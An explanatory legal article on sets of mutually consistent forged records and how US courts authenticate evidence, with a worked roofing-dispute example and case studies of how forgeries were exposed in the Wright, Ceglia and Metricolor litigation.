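# Fabricated Evidence Chains and How Courts Authenticate Evidence

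## What is a fabricated evidence chain?

A fabricated evidence chain is a set of forged records made to agree with one another in support of one false account. The set might include emails, invoices, chat messages and recordings, and it persuades because each record seems to confirm the rest. *AI-generated evidence*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American state judges, says that forged evidence is an old problem for courts, but that artificial intelligence has made it easier to alter digital evidence, or create it from nothing, so that it looks real. American courts mostly assess the authenticity of each item separately, and they require little evidence that an item is genuine.

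An invented dispute shows the problem. A building contractor bought roof panels from a supplier, and the panels leaked. The contractor sues, claiming that the supplier's sales manager agreed to pay $48,000 to have them replaced. The manager denies ever agreeing to anything. To prove the agreement, the contractor offers six records:

- an email thread of 3 March, in which the manager offers $48,000
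- a calendar entry for a call between the two on 4 March at 2 p.m.
- a recording of that call, in which a voice like the manager's repeats the figure
- a PDF of the agreement, dated 6 March, with the manager's signature
- an invoice for $48,000, dated 9 March, which refers to the agreement
- screenshots of a chat on 20 March, in which the manager apologises for paying late

### Why six records persuade more than one

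Someone who has seen only the email thread could explain it innocently. The manager may have mistyped a figure, been floating an idea, or been writing about a different job. The other five records count against these explanations. A typing error on 3 March does not explain why the same figure comes up in a phone call on 4 March or appears above a signature on 6 March. Anyone who still doubts the agreement has to explain all six records, which is harder. This is good reasoning, and people rely on it every day, but it depends on the records having been created independently.

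A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the records being independent. Suppose a juror starts with even odds on whether the supplier agreed. Suppose also that a real agreement would always leave all six kinds of record, and that without an agreement, a false or misleading record of any one kind would still turn up one time in ten. The email thread then moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the agreement. If false or misleading records arise independently of one another, each of the other five records multiplies the odds by ten again, bringing the total to a million to one.

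Now suppose that false records turn up only because the contractor forges them, and that a contractor who forges one forges all six. The chance of seeing six false records is then the same as the chance of seeing one, which is still one in ten, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. The last five records add nothing because all six depend on one person's word. A juror who multiplied anyway would overrate the evidence by a factor of 100,000.

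Most real cases will lie somewhere between these two. Forgery takes work, so a large set of records is some evidence of honesty if most forgers would have stopped at the email. If only one forger in fifty would make the other five records, the full set is worth odds of 500 to 1. If every second forger would, the figure drops to 20 to 1. The value of agreement between records therefore depends partly on how much work it takes to produce. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many-step tasks using tools such as software and files, would push the figure back towards 10 to 1 if it could produce the other five records in an afternoon.

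Consistency among the records is not suspicious in itself. An honest contractor with a real agreement would hold the same six records, and would also have made two of them, the invoice and the calendar entry. An independent source helps to tell the honest contractor from the forger. This is a record whose content the suspected forger could not have written or changed, such as the phone company's log of calls on 4 March. If the log shows no call between the two numbers, the recording and the calendar entry are both doubtful, and so is the contractor's word for the other four records.

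The mistake has already cost people money outside court. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) describes two such frauds. In 2019, the head of a British company sent nearly £200,000 to a supplier's account in Hungary after a phone call in which AI imitated the voice of the parent company's chief executive. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25.6 million after a videoconference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, all of them fake. The British executive relied on one fake voice, whereas the Hong Kong worker relied on a whole meeting of fake participants, none of whom could contradict the others.

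### What the term covers

The definition has three parts. There are several forged records, someone has made them fit together, and the account they support is false. The forger may be one person or a group working together, since in either case the records share an origin and cannot check one another. Genuine records may sit among the forged ones. The contractor and the manager might really have spoken on 4 March, about a delivery, in which case the phone log would support a calendar entry that belongs to a false story. Nor does the definition require AI. (The "chain" here has nothing to do with the chain of custody, which is lawyers' term for the record of who has handled an item of evidence and when.)

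A deepfake is a single image, video, recording or document that someone has made or altered with generative AI (AI that produces new text, pictures or sound) and passed off as genuine. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic clips with celebrities' faces swapped in. According to Grossman and Grimm, it now refers to almost any fake media, while "cheap fake" and "shallow fake" refer to forgeries made with ordinary editing tools. A single deepfake can do serious harm on its own. In December 2023, a recording surfaced in which a Maryland high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and the principal was put on leave after an outcry. Months later, it emerged that the school's athletic director had made the recording, and the email that spread it was traced to a server connected to the director.

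A chain may contain deepfakes, cheap fakes or both. In the roofing dispute, a forger would probably want AI to imitate the manager's voice, but could type an invoice or a calendar entry without it. A test that looks for traces of AI in each file could therefore correctly find none in the invoice, even though the invoice is false.

Genuine records can also mislead, but they call for a different response. Suppose the manager did write the emails of 3 March, but another message in the thread made the offer conditional on approval from head office, which never came. A contractor who leaves out that message creates a false impression without forging anything. The supplier can correct it by producing the missing message. If the thread is forged, there is no missing message to produce, and the supplier has to prove that the conversation never took place.

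Invented legal citations are a third category, although news coverage often groups them with the others as AI fakery in court. They refer to court decisions that a chatbot made up and a lawyer or litigant failed to check. *AZ Court of Appeals* (Small, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an Arizona appeals court warned that it can punish people for filing them even if they never meant to mislead anyone. An invented citation misstates the law, and a judge can expose it by looking for the case. Forged emails are harder to check because they misstate what happened between two people, and there is no public library of private emails. Forging six matching records of a debt also takes intent, whereas carelessness is enough to produce an invented citation.

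### How a trial deals with an exhibit

An exhibit is a document, recording or object that a party puts forward as evidence. The party offering it is its proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. In the roofing dispute, the contractor is the proponent of all six exhibits and the supplier is the opponent. In a jury trial, the judge decides which exhibits the jury may see, and the jury decides what they prove. A forged record therefore succeeds only if the judge admits it and the jury then believes it. In a trial without a jury, the judge makes both decisions.

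An exhibit is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is. The contractor says the thread consists of emails the manager sent on 3 March. If the manager sent them, they are authentic, even if the manager lied in every line.

An exhibit's authenticity does not determine whether its content is true. If the manager really had promised the $48,000 over lunch, with no witnesses, and the contractor later typed up an email to prove it, the email would be forged even though what it said was true.

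Reliability is whether the process that produced a piece of information tends to give right answers. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity. (Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in federal courts.) A printout can be undoubtedly authentic, because the program did produce it, and still be worthless because the program is bad at comparing art.

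Judges apply two standards of proof when they decide whether to admit evidence. Under the preponderance standard, the judge must personally find that a fact is more likely than not to be true. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that this standard governs the ordinary preliminary questions on which admission depends. Under the lower sufficiency standard, which the Court explained in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge asks only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the fact. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies the sufficiency standard to authenticity.

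The sufficiency and preponderance standards use the same threshold, more likely than not, but differ in whose judgement counts. A judge who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the emails are real would have to keep them out under the preponderance standard. Under the sufficiency standard, the same judge should let the jury see them, as long as reasonable people could disagree and no other rule excludes them.

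Suppose the contractor testifies that these are the emails the manager sent, and the manager testifies to having written none of them. The contractor's testimony will usually meet the sufficiency standard, and the jury can decide whom to believe. Under the preponderance standard, the judge would have to weigh the two witnesses, and if the judge found them equally convincing, the contractor would lose because the burden is on the proponent. Furman includes draft commentary on a possible future rule for deepfakes, according to which such testimony would satisfy the sufficiency standard but would not ordinarily satisfy the preponderance standard once the opponent had produced evidence of fakery. One reason given in the commentary is that a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. A fabricated chain can be a worse problem, because the witness who vouches for all six exhibits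 may be the person who forged them.

### Acknowledged and concealed AI output

Grossman and Grimm distinguish two kinds of AI-generated evidence. It is "acknowledged" when nobody disputes that an AI system produced it, and "unacknowledged" when one party says that the item is an authentic record of what happened and the other says that it is an AI fabrication. NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* makes the same distinction and counts the disclosed enhancement of a photograph or sound recording as acknowledged. If the contractor tells the court that software removed the background noise from the call of 4 March, the parties can argue about whether the software changed any words. But if the contractor presents the recording as untouched and the supplier replies that AI made the voice, they are arguing about whether the call happened at all.

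A well-known example of the acknowledged kind is the video that Christopher Pelkey's family played in 2025, when an Arizona court sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for killing him. The video opened with a statement that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*. In September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing because the video was not reliable, as CBS News reported in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

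The label "unacknowledged" is slightly awkward because it covers every item that an opponent calls fake, including some that are genuine. The NCSC is careful to write "alleged" before it. An honest contractor with six real records could face the same accusation as a forger. The liar's dividend is the advantage a party gains by calling genuine evidence fake, now that people know fakes exist. Any rule that makes forged records harder to admit risks increasing that advantage.

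Courts also apply a stricter standard to AI output when its use is disclosed than when it is hidden. When an expert witness openly relies on an AI system, the party offering the testimony must persuade the judge that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. A party who uses the same technology to write an email, without disclosing it, needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the email real.

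## How do US courts decide that evidence is authentic, and can exhibits vouch for each other?

Federal judges use the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) to decide whether a jury may see an exhibit. The rules allow one exhibit to help authenticate another, and they do not require the supporting exhibit to come from an independent source. Someone who forges six matching records can therefore use each one to help get the others before a jury.

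### From relevance to the jury's decision

An exhibit must first be relevant, which under Rule 401 means that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The email thread of 3 March is relevant if the manager wrote it, but if the contractor did, it is not evidence of what the manager agreed to. When relevance depends on another fact in this way, Rule 104(b) requires the proponent to meet the sufficiency standard for that fact. The rule's drafters gave the similar example of a letter that seems to come from someone, which cannot prove an admission by that person unless he or she wrote or authorised it. The law professor Daniel Capra, reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, quotes this example in a memorandum for the committee (2026).

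Rule 901(a) sets the same standard for authenticity, but most other preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified to testify, fall under Rule 104(a) and the preponderance standard.

The sufficiency standard gives a judge little room to act on doubts about a witness, because under *Huddleston* the judge may not weigh credibility. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), the trial judge heard three government witnesses, found them all credible, and ruled that no reasonable person could find the defendant's Idaho birth certificate "substantively genuine". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was an error. The certificate was an official state document, which gave a juror enough reason to accept it, whatever the judge thought of the witnesses.

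A judge may also admit an exhibit on condition that the proof comes later. The contractor could show the jury the emails on Monday and play the recording that supports them on Wednesday. Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude relevant evidence only if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value.

Once the judge admits an exhibit, the jury decides whether it is genuine. Rule 104(e) preserves the supplier's right to attack it, so the manager can deny writing the emails and an expert can explain what looks wrong with them. Delfino (2025), in *Litigation Strategies for Dealing with "Deepfake" Evidence in Federal Court*, advises lawyers who suspect a fake to raise it before trial, when the judge can hold a hearing on how the file was created and who has handled it. The judge will probably exclude the file if the hearing exposes it as fake, but may still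 let the jury see it in a close case.

There is some disagreement about what the proponent must support. On the usual view, the contractor must offer evidence that the manager wrote the emails, because their relevance depends on it. Johnson (2025) argues that Rule 901 requires support only for what the proponent chooses to claim about the exhibit. A contractor who claimed only that the chat screenshots came from the contractor's own phone would then have to support only that claim, and any further check would have to come from another rule.

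### Ways to authenticate a digital record

Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of evidence sufficient to authenticate an exhibit, and a proponent can choose whichever is easiest. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge (Rule 901(b)(1)). The contractor can testify to receiving the emails from the manager's address and to taking part in the call. Under Rule 901(b)(5), anyone who has heard a voice in circumstances that connect it with the speaker can also give an opinion identifying that voice on a recording.

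*Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case decided in Virginia in 2026, resembled the roofing dispute. One party offered a recording of a phone call to enforce a settlement agreement, and the other claimed the recording was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording as authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. In the memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra objects that such an identification is not enough when a deepfake can fool people who know the voice.

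Rule 901(b)(4) allows authentication by an item's contents and other distinctive characteristics, "taken together with all the circumstances". For an email, these might include the sender's address, a habitual sign-off and knowledge of the job. The circumstances might also include other exhibits.

Rule 901(b)(9) applies to the output of a process or system, such as a phone company's call log, and requires evidence that the system produces an accurate result. This requirement is unusual for an authentication rule because it concerns reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that a search of two large legal databases found only 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and 1 April 2026. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them,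 and in the other seven they excluded it or held that the trial judge should have done so.

The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. The court itself identified the rule as a suitable method in ten cases, and the opponent cited it in eight, often to argue that the offering party should have used it (the groups overlap). Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, and four mentioned distinctive characteristics. In ten of the 17 cases where the offering party had not relied on the rule, the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible.

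The essay acknowledges that nineteen opinions cannot show how often trial judges use the rule, because many rulings on exhibits never appear in a written opinion. But the opinions suggest that a proponent who cannot prove that a system is accurate can often authenticate an exhibit another way. The contractor, for example, could authenticate the emails by testimony without offering any evidence about the email system.

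### What a certificate proves

Rule 902 lets a proponent authenticate some kinds of record with a signed certificate instead of a live witness. The proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice and make the record and certificate available for inspection.

A certificate under Rule 902(11) can authenticate a business record. The custodian or another qualified person certifies that someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time of the event it describes, and that the business routinely makes and keeps such records. The certificate shows that the record genuinely came from the business, but it does not settle every question about the underlying transaction. For example, a bank's certified statement can show that $48,000 left an account without showing what the payment was for.

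The certificate's value also depends on who signs it. A phone company that certifies its call log has no stake in the roofing dispute. But Rule 902(11) does not require the custodian to be independent of the parties, so the contractor's bookkeeper could certify the contractor's invoices.

Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that it combines the accuracy test of Rule 901(b)(9) with the certificate procedure for business records. According to LexBlog, a certificate for a computer's log of connected USB drives must describe how the operating system records each connection, how that process gives an accurate result, and how the exhibit reflects the log's contents. The certificate would not show who plugged in the drive. It also does not address the hearsay rule, which restricts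 the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Joseph notes in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that Rule 902(13) does not require the foundation that gets business records past a hearsay objection.

Judges have rejected certificates that don't address the system's accuracy. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a federal judge in New York refused to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal judge in Mississippi found the same kind of gap in certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses both rulings as examples of courts treating reliability as part of authentication.

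Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device or file. Whoever signs the certificate will usually have confirmed that the copy matches its source by comparing hashes, short values that change if a file changes. Hansen, in *Deepfakes May Be Fiction, But They Carry Real Evidentiary Risks In Court*, points out that a match does not prove that the source file depicts real events. If the contractor had put a forged recording on a phone, a technician could truthfully certify a perfect copy of it. Delfino suggests that a judge with credible concerns about a recording can decline a certificate under Rule 902(13) or (14) and require a qualified person to testify about how the recording was made and handled.

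### Circular support

Suppose the supplier objects that anyone could have typed the emails of 3 March. Under Rule 901(b)(4), the contractor can answer that the sender knew which panels had leaked, that a voice on the recording repeats the figure, and that a signed agreement followed three days later. If the supplier then objects to the recording, the contractor can point to the calendar entry and the emails. Every answer refers to another exhibit that the contractor could have forged.

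Matching details are good evidence of authorship when the suspected forger could not have supplied them. If the emails quoted a job number that existed only in the supplier's internal system, the contractor could hardly have guessed it. The leak, the date and the figure of $48,000 are weaker evidence because the contractor either knew them already or could have made them up. Even the job number would be weaker evidence if the emails surfaced only after the supplier had handed over its internal files during the lawsuit, because the contractor could have copied it from those files.

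Rule 901(b)(4) does not distinguish between these kinds of detail. A judge could still distinguish between them when considering "all the circumstances" but might hesitate, because deciding that the contractor probably invented a detail comes close to weighing the contractor's credibility.

Two neighbouring rules do contain some protection against circular proof. Rule 901(b)(3) allows an expert or the jury to compare a disputed signature with a known one, but only if the proponent has authenticated the known signature. Under Rule 801(d)(2), the judge may consider an alleged conspirator's statement when deciding whether there was a conspiracy, but the statement cannot establish the conspiracy by itself. The first protection would not help much against a fabricated chain, since the contractor's testimony could authenticate both items. A version of the second would help more, because records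 from the proponent's own files could not authenticate one another without some outside support.

Such a limit would also hurt honest people. Two people who make a deal by email and phone may leave no outside record of it, and if one dies or denies the deal, the matching messages may be the other's only evidence.

### The contractor's six records in court

Under the current federal rules, the contractor's own testimony would probably be enough to authenticate all six records, despite the manager's denial. Most of the remaining objections come from other rules.

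| Record | How the contractor could authenticate it | Main remaining objection | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email thread | Testimony about receiving it; the address and contents | Little, because the emails are themselves the offer | Admit |
| Calendar entry | Testimony about making it | Hearsay, as the contractor's own earlier statement | Admit if the contractor kept the calendar as a routine business record |
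| Recording | Testimony about the call; a witness who knows the voice | The supplier may demand the original file | Admit |
| Signed PDF | Testimony about receiving it; comparison of signatures | Whether the manager ever signed anything | Admit, and leave the dispute to the jury |
| Invoice | The bookkeeper's testimony or certificate | Hearsay, and doubts about trustworthiness | Admit if the contractor issued invoices routinely |
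| Chat screenshots | Testimony about the exchange; the contents | Hearsay, unless the manager wrote the messages | Depends on the court |

The emails and the agreement largely avoid the hearsay rule because, if real, their words have legal effect as the offer and the contract. But the contractor wants the jury to treat the chat's apology for paying late as true, so it is hearsay unless an exemption applies. The obvious exemption covers statements by an opposing party, including an employee's statements about matters within the job. It applies only if the manager really wrote the messages, and courts disagree about who decides that.

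In *United States v. Gil* (1995), the Ninth Circuit left such a question to the jury. In *United States v. Brinson* (2014), the Tenth Circuit required the judge to find it more likely than not that the defendant had made the statements. Capra, writing for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, considers the second approach correct, and a proposed amendment to Rule 104(a) would add that preponderance standard to the rule's text. Both cases concerned criminal defendants, but the same reasoning should apply to the sales manager. A judge who followed *Brinson* might therefore exclude the chat after admitting the emails. Even then, the support could still be circular, because the judge could consider the other five exhibits when ruling on the chat.

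The rule that requires an original would catch few digital forgeries. Under Rule 1001(d), a printout or other readable output of electronically stored information counts as an original if it reflects the information accurately, so an accurate printout of a forged PDF is an original of that PDF. If the parties dispute whether a document ever existed, the jury decides under Rule 1008.

The judge could make all six rulings without deciding whether the records have independent origins. The supplier's lawyer would have to raise that question with the jury, which would already have the six admitted exhibits.

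### *Matter of M.S.*

New York's highest court took a stricter view of matching details in February 2026. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote for a 4–3 majority in a child-protection case that rested entirely on three videos. They appeared to show a mother's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter in 2019. The FBI had found them on the computer of a man it was investigating for trading child abuse images. The man told an agent that he had hacked into home security cameras. Neither he nor anyone in the family testified.

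The trial judge admitted the videos after hearing from two witnesses. An FBI agent explained how he had found them and said he had noticed no sign of tampering. A state police investigator testified that the family's living room matched the one on screen, and that the home contained cameras and objects like those in the videos. The mother had also identified her boyfriend and daughter from screenshots.

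The majority held that this was not enough. The hacker had saved only excerpts from a longer camera feed, which nobody recovered, and had not explained how he chose them or what he left out. The FBI recovered the videos roughly two and a half years after they were copied. In *People v. Patterson* (1999), the same court had found the evidence authenticating a shop's surveillance tape inadequate even though the owner gave the tape to the police within two weeks. Wilson also noted that nobody had asked the FBI agent whether he had examined the videos for tampering or used any forensic tool.

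The investigator's evidence about the living room was not enough to authenticate the videos. Wilson wrote that deepfakes have made matching details "a more suspect form of authentication", because most fabricated videos start from real images of real people and places. An accurate picture of a room is weak evidence that the events shown in it took place. The majority held only that the county had not done enough to show that the videos were genuine. It did not find that they were fake, and it accepted that circumstantial evidence can still be relevant to authentication.

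The dissenting judges thought the ruling would put children in danger. Judge Troutman pointed out that nobody had used the word "deepfake" at trial, and asked how a proponent could answer an unsupported accusation of fakery if circumstantial evidence was not enough. Judge Singas listed details that were harder to explain as forgery. The boyfriend's locked bedroom had no camera, and police had found objects there that appeared in the abuse itself. In one video, the boyfriend asked the girl whether a spot on her arm was where she "got her shot", and the date stamp was from shortly after a doctor's office had vaccinated her.

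These details deserve more weight than the furniture, which the hacker could see through the living-room camera. The vaccination is weaker evidence than it first appears, since a forger could have kept a real conversation and altered what happened around it. The objects from the bedroom are harder to explain away, and the majority did not discuss them separately. The majority's warning is most convincing for details that a forger could have copied.

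*Matter of M.S.* applies New York law and does not bind federal courts. Other state courts have been more willing to rely on circumstantial evidence. Hansen cites *Mooney v. State* (2024), in which Maryland's highest court held that testimony and circumstantial evidence together can authenticate a video, even if no witness has personal knowledge of everything it shows.

Even the New York approach would probably not stop a dishonest contractor. Under *Patterson*, a witness to the recorded events can authenticate a recording by testifying that it is accurate. The county lost because it had no such witness, although its videos may well have been genuine. The contractor could pass the same test by lying under oath about having been on the call of 4 March and about the recording being accurate.

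## How were large sets of forged records exposed before generative AI?

Forged records can easily reach a jury, so the opposing party usually has to expose them. Three long lawsuits show how opponents have done this. The forgers used ordinary editing, backdating and, in one case, scissors and tape.

Three kinds of fault can expose a forged set of records. A single document may contain an anachronism, for example if the roofing contractor's invoice used a font that had not been released by 9 March. Two documents may contradict each other, for example if the calendar puts the call at 2 p.m. but the voices on the recording discuss that evening's news. Or the documents may all be consistent with each other but conflict with an independent source, such as the phone company's log.

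### The claim to have invented Bitcoin

In October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of the digital currency Bitcoin in a paper now known as the White Paper. Craig Wright, who had worked in IT security in Australia, later claimed to be Satoshi. In February 2021, his solicitors asked the nonprofit Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) and its member companies to remove the paper from their websites. COPA sued him that April for a declaration that he had not written the paper.

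The High Court of England and Wales heard *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* without a jury, over 22 days in February and March 2024. The judge, Mellor (2024), found that Wright had lied "extensively and repeatedly", mostly about documents he had forged, including drafts of the White Paper, emails and accounting records.

Mellor ruled on more than 40 alleged forgeries, and AIPPI's *COPA v Wright* reports that he found for COPA on every one. The true number of forgeries is probably much higher. *A different way to defraud*, by COPA's solicitors Bird & Bird, refers to hundreds of forged documents. Wright's lawyers estimated that COPA wanted to add about 400 allegations to its original handful, but Mellor allowed 50 and later cut them to 20 to keep the trial manageable. COPA then added 20 from a late batch of evidence and another about an email Wright forged during the trial.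 Mellor also made a general finding that the documents COPA had been unable to pursue were not authentic.

COPA's examiner, Madden, wrote a first report of about 970 pages, including appendices. He and Wright's expert then considered 47 of the documents Wright mainly relied on. They agreed that 32 had manipulated dates or were unreliable for other reasons, but at that stage they still disagreed about the other 15.

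Some faults were within single documents. Wright put forward files for the White Paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and argued that merely having them was evidence that he wrote the paper, because reconstructing them from the published version was impractical. Under the heading "Impossibility", Mellor discussed six features of the files that the software of 2008 could not have supplied, including fontspec, a package for choosing fonts, and arrows.meta, a library for drawing arrowheads.

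Other faults appeared only when someone compared two records. The High Court of Justice's *COPA v Wright Judgment* (2024) describes several deeds and emails about the "Tulip Trust", which Wright said held his bitcoin. One deed, dated October 2012, named a company that Wright did not acquire until 2014. His explanations also conflicted. He blamed suspicious metadata on employees who had kept using his old research files, but he also said he had put those files beyond his own use by placing them in the trust.

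The most damaging contradictions came from people and organisations that Wright did not control. His companies had claimed large tax refunds in Australia, and the tax office's copies of some emails differed from the versions he submitted. His tax lawyers stopped acting for him in July 2015, saying that the differences were "intended to support the position Craig wanted to advance". Some of his invoices carried a business number that the authorities had not yet issued on the invoice date.

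One of Wright's companies had also claimed AU$2 million for research help from David Rees, an elderly British mathematician. Wright said Rees had received Bitcoin rights as payment after June 2013. Rees's daughters told the tax office that by then their father was in a nursing home and no longer used a computer. Wright could not make their account fit his claim the way he could make an invoice match an email.

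### An email forged during the trial

One late forgery had all three kinds of fault. Wright relied on screenshots of accounting records that seemed to show Bitcoin dealings in 2009 and 2010. Experts for both sides had agreed that one set of the underlying data dated from 2020. Wright testified that his former solicitors, Ontier, had taken the screenshots and had been able to log in to the accounts since late 2019. If so, the data must have existed before 2020. Ontier replied that it had first received the login details on 9 March 2020.

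On 18 February 2024, during the trial, Wright sent his wife an email that appeared to date from 2 December 2019. In it, Wright told a solicitor at Ontier that he had added him as a user of the accounts. She forwarded it to Wright's current solicitors, and five days later he told the court that he had emails to prove his point. His solicitors asked Ontier to check.

Mellor accepted the following evidence that the email was forged:

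- Inside the email, a logo carried a hidden time stamp from 18 February 2024, and a Google server code had a format that Google did not use before 2022.
- Ontier held a genuine reply from Wright in the same email thread. It concerned an old company file and did not mention the accounts.
- Mail servers at Google, at the email company Mimecast and at Ontier had logged another copy of the forged message, sent to Ontier on 18 February 2024.

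Wright suggested that an unknown enemy had bugged his house and sent Ontier a fake copy to discredit him. Mellor went through each event this story required and called the story absurd.

COPA formally alleged this forgery 11 days after Wright sent the email to his wife. It could act that quickly in large part because Ontier had kept its records and answered promptly, and because Wright waived the confidentiality that normally protects messages between a client and a lawyer. Without that waiver, COPA might never have seen the emails.

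### What it took to expose Wright

COPA's case took almost three years to reach a result, and others had doubted Wright's documents long before that. An American magistrate judge found in 2019 that he had presented altered documents in another lawsuit. English courts generally do not admit another court's findings as evidence, so COPA had to prove the forgeries again from the documents themselves.

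Wright also kept replacing evidence that had failed. Two weeks after COPA served Madden's first report in September 2023, he said he had found two storage drives in a drawer at home. One supposedly held a snapshot of his files from 31 October 2007, exactly a year before the White Paper appeared. Mellor delayed the trial by three weeks so that experts could examine the new material. COPA (2024) then published a summary of both sides' expert findings and concluded that these documents were also forged. In all, Wright handed over documents in 28 batches, the last during the trial.

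Each replacement might have repaired a gap in the story, but it also gave the examiners something new to test. A fabricated chain is meant to make the records support one another, but Mellor noted that the forgery allegations were "mutually supportive". If all the records depend on one person's honesty, proof that this person forged many of them is a good reason to doubt the rest.

The available figures give only a rough idea of the cost. Simkins' *All wrong for Wright* reports that Mellor froze £6 million of Wright's assets in March 2024, and suggests that COPA's work on expert evidence probably made the order larger. In July, Mellor (2024) recorded in *COPA v Wright Judgment* that Wright had agreed to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which resolves doubts about the amount in the winner's favour.

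### *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg*

Paul Ceglia, a wood pellet salesman from western New York, sued Facebook and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in June 2010. Zuckerberg had programmed for Ceglia's company, StreetFax, while a student at Harvard. According to Fortune (2015), Ceglia produced a contract dated 2003 that he said entitled him to half of Facebook. He later submitted what he said were emails between the two men.

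The best evidence against the contract came from one of Ceglia's old emails. Experts working with one of his law firms recovered scans of a different contract, which he had emailed to a lawyer on 3 March 2004. That contract covered only StreetFax and did not mention Facebook, as Fortune (2012) reported. The firm withdrew the day the scans were recovered, but Ceglia's other lawyers filed the disputed contract again. One of them, Robert Brownlie, told a newspaper that he had "100 percent confidence" in it, according to ABA Journal's *Facebook Alleges Scam by Plaintiff Seeking Corporate Stake*.

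Ceglia had sent the scans himself, so they do not quite fit the definition of an independent source. But he sent them six years before the lawsuit, when he had no obvious reason to invent a contract that left Facebook out. And once the lawyer had received the email, Ceglia could not have changed the lawyer's copy by changing his own.

Harvard's email server was a clearer independent source. According to the defence's findings, set out in a filing in *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg et al*, the server held none of the emails Ceglia relied on but many genuine emails between him and Zuckerberg about StreetFax. Ceglia disputed the findings. In one of the genuine emails, described by Datamation, Zuckerberg said he would stop working on the project.

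Missing emails are weaker evidence than a contradictory record. Zuckerberg could have deleted messages from his own account, and an honest person in Ceglia's position would have raised that possibility. The surviving StreetFax emails make it less likely that the whole correspondence had disappeared, but they don't rule out selective deletion. The 2004 scans matter more because deleting emails at Harvard would not explain why Ceglia had sent his lawyer a different contract.

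According to the defence, chemical tests also showed that the handwritten ink on the paper contract was less than two years old, and an examiner who studied the typesetting called the document an "amateurish forgery". Facebook's lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that Ceglia had first said the emails were on his parents' computers, but later admitted that he had no actual emails on any computer.

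In March 2013, 33 months after Ceglia sued, Magistrate Judge Leslie Foschio recommended dismissing the case. Foschio found "clear and convincing evidence" that the contract was a recent fabrication, according to TechCentral.ie's *Judge recommends dismissal of lawsuit against Facebook*. That standard is higher than preponderance of the evidence. In the 155-page recommendation, Foschio described Ceglia's arguments as largely "self-defeating inconsistencies" (Stempel and Raymond, 2013).

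Prosecutors had charged Ceglia with fraud the previous October, and he later fled while on bail. Facebook sued some of his law firms, alleging they knew or should have known about the forgery. A New York appeals court rejected that claim in 2015 because Facebook had not supported it with enough facts.

### *Metricolor v. L'Oreal*

Salvatore D'Amico and his son Stephen founded Metricolor to sell a system for storing and dispensing hair dye. The company sued the cosmetics group L'Oréal in 2018, and its case eventually rested on an early version of the system, which used a plastic bottle, a stopper with an ordinary hole and a syringe. Metricolor said this version was a trade secret that it had shown to L'Oréal. Little documentary evidence supported either claim, and Snyder (2024), in *Metricolor, LLC v. L'Oreal USA, Inc*, found that Salvatore D'Amico had fabricated most of it.

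The judge discussed five sets of records that helped fill gaps in Metricolor's story. On 29 March 2016, D'Amico emailed L'Oréal that he could not supply filled samples at the time. In March 2020, he used scissors, tape and a copier to forge an email with the same date that offered a prototype and parts. A sheet of test results dated October 2014 was actually from November 2020, and D'Amico had added a line about the ordinary stopper. He admitted writing at least the first page of some supposedly contemporaneous handwritten notes years later.

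Computer records showed when D'Amico had created or changed several of the files. The email could have been caught more simply, because Metricolor had given L'Oréal both versions in the same 5,387-page PDF. The text added to the test results came to light because Rand Brenner, who was not a party to the case, still had the original file from 2014.

L'Oréal raised its suspicions in September 2021. In November 2022, the judge called Metricolor's conduct "completely improper" but refused to end the case. The evidence became much stronger after L'Oréal learned that Metricolor's own expert had secretly copied D'Amico's computer in October 2021. L'Oréal's expert compared this copy with one made two months later and found that more than 50,000 files had disappeared. The recovered files included an email in which D'Amico described a supposed trial with 12 hairstylists, admitted that it was a lie,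 and said nobody could prove it had not happened.

Metricolor said D'Amico had made the records to help his lawyers, who then handed them over by mistake. Snyder thought the records were far too detailed for that explanation. In March 2024, 30 months after L'Oréal's first accusation, she imposed a terminating sanction, which ends a party's case because of its misconduct.

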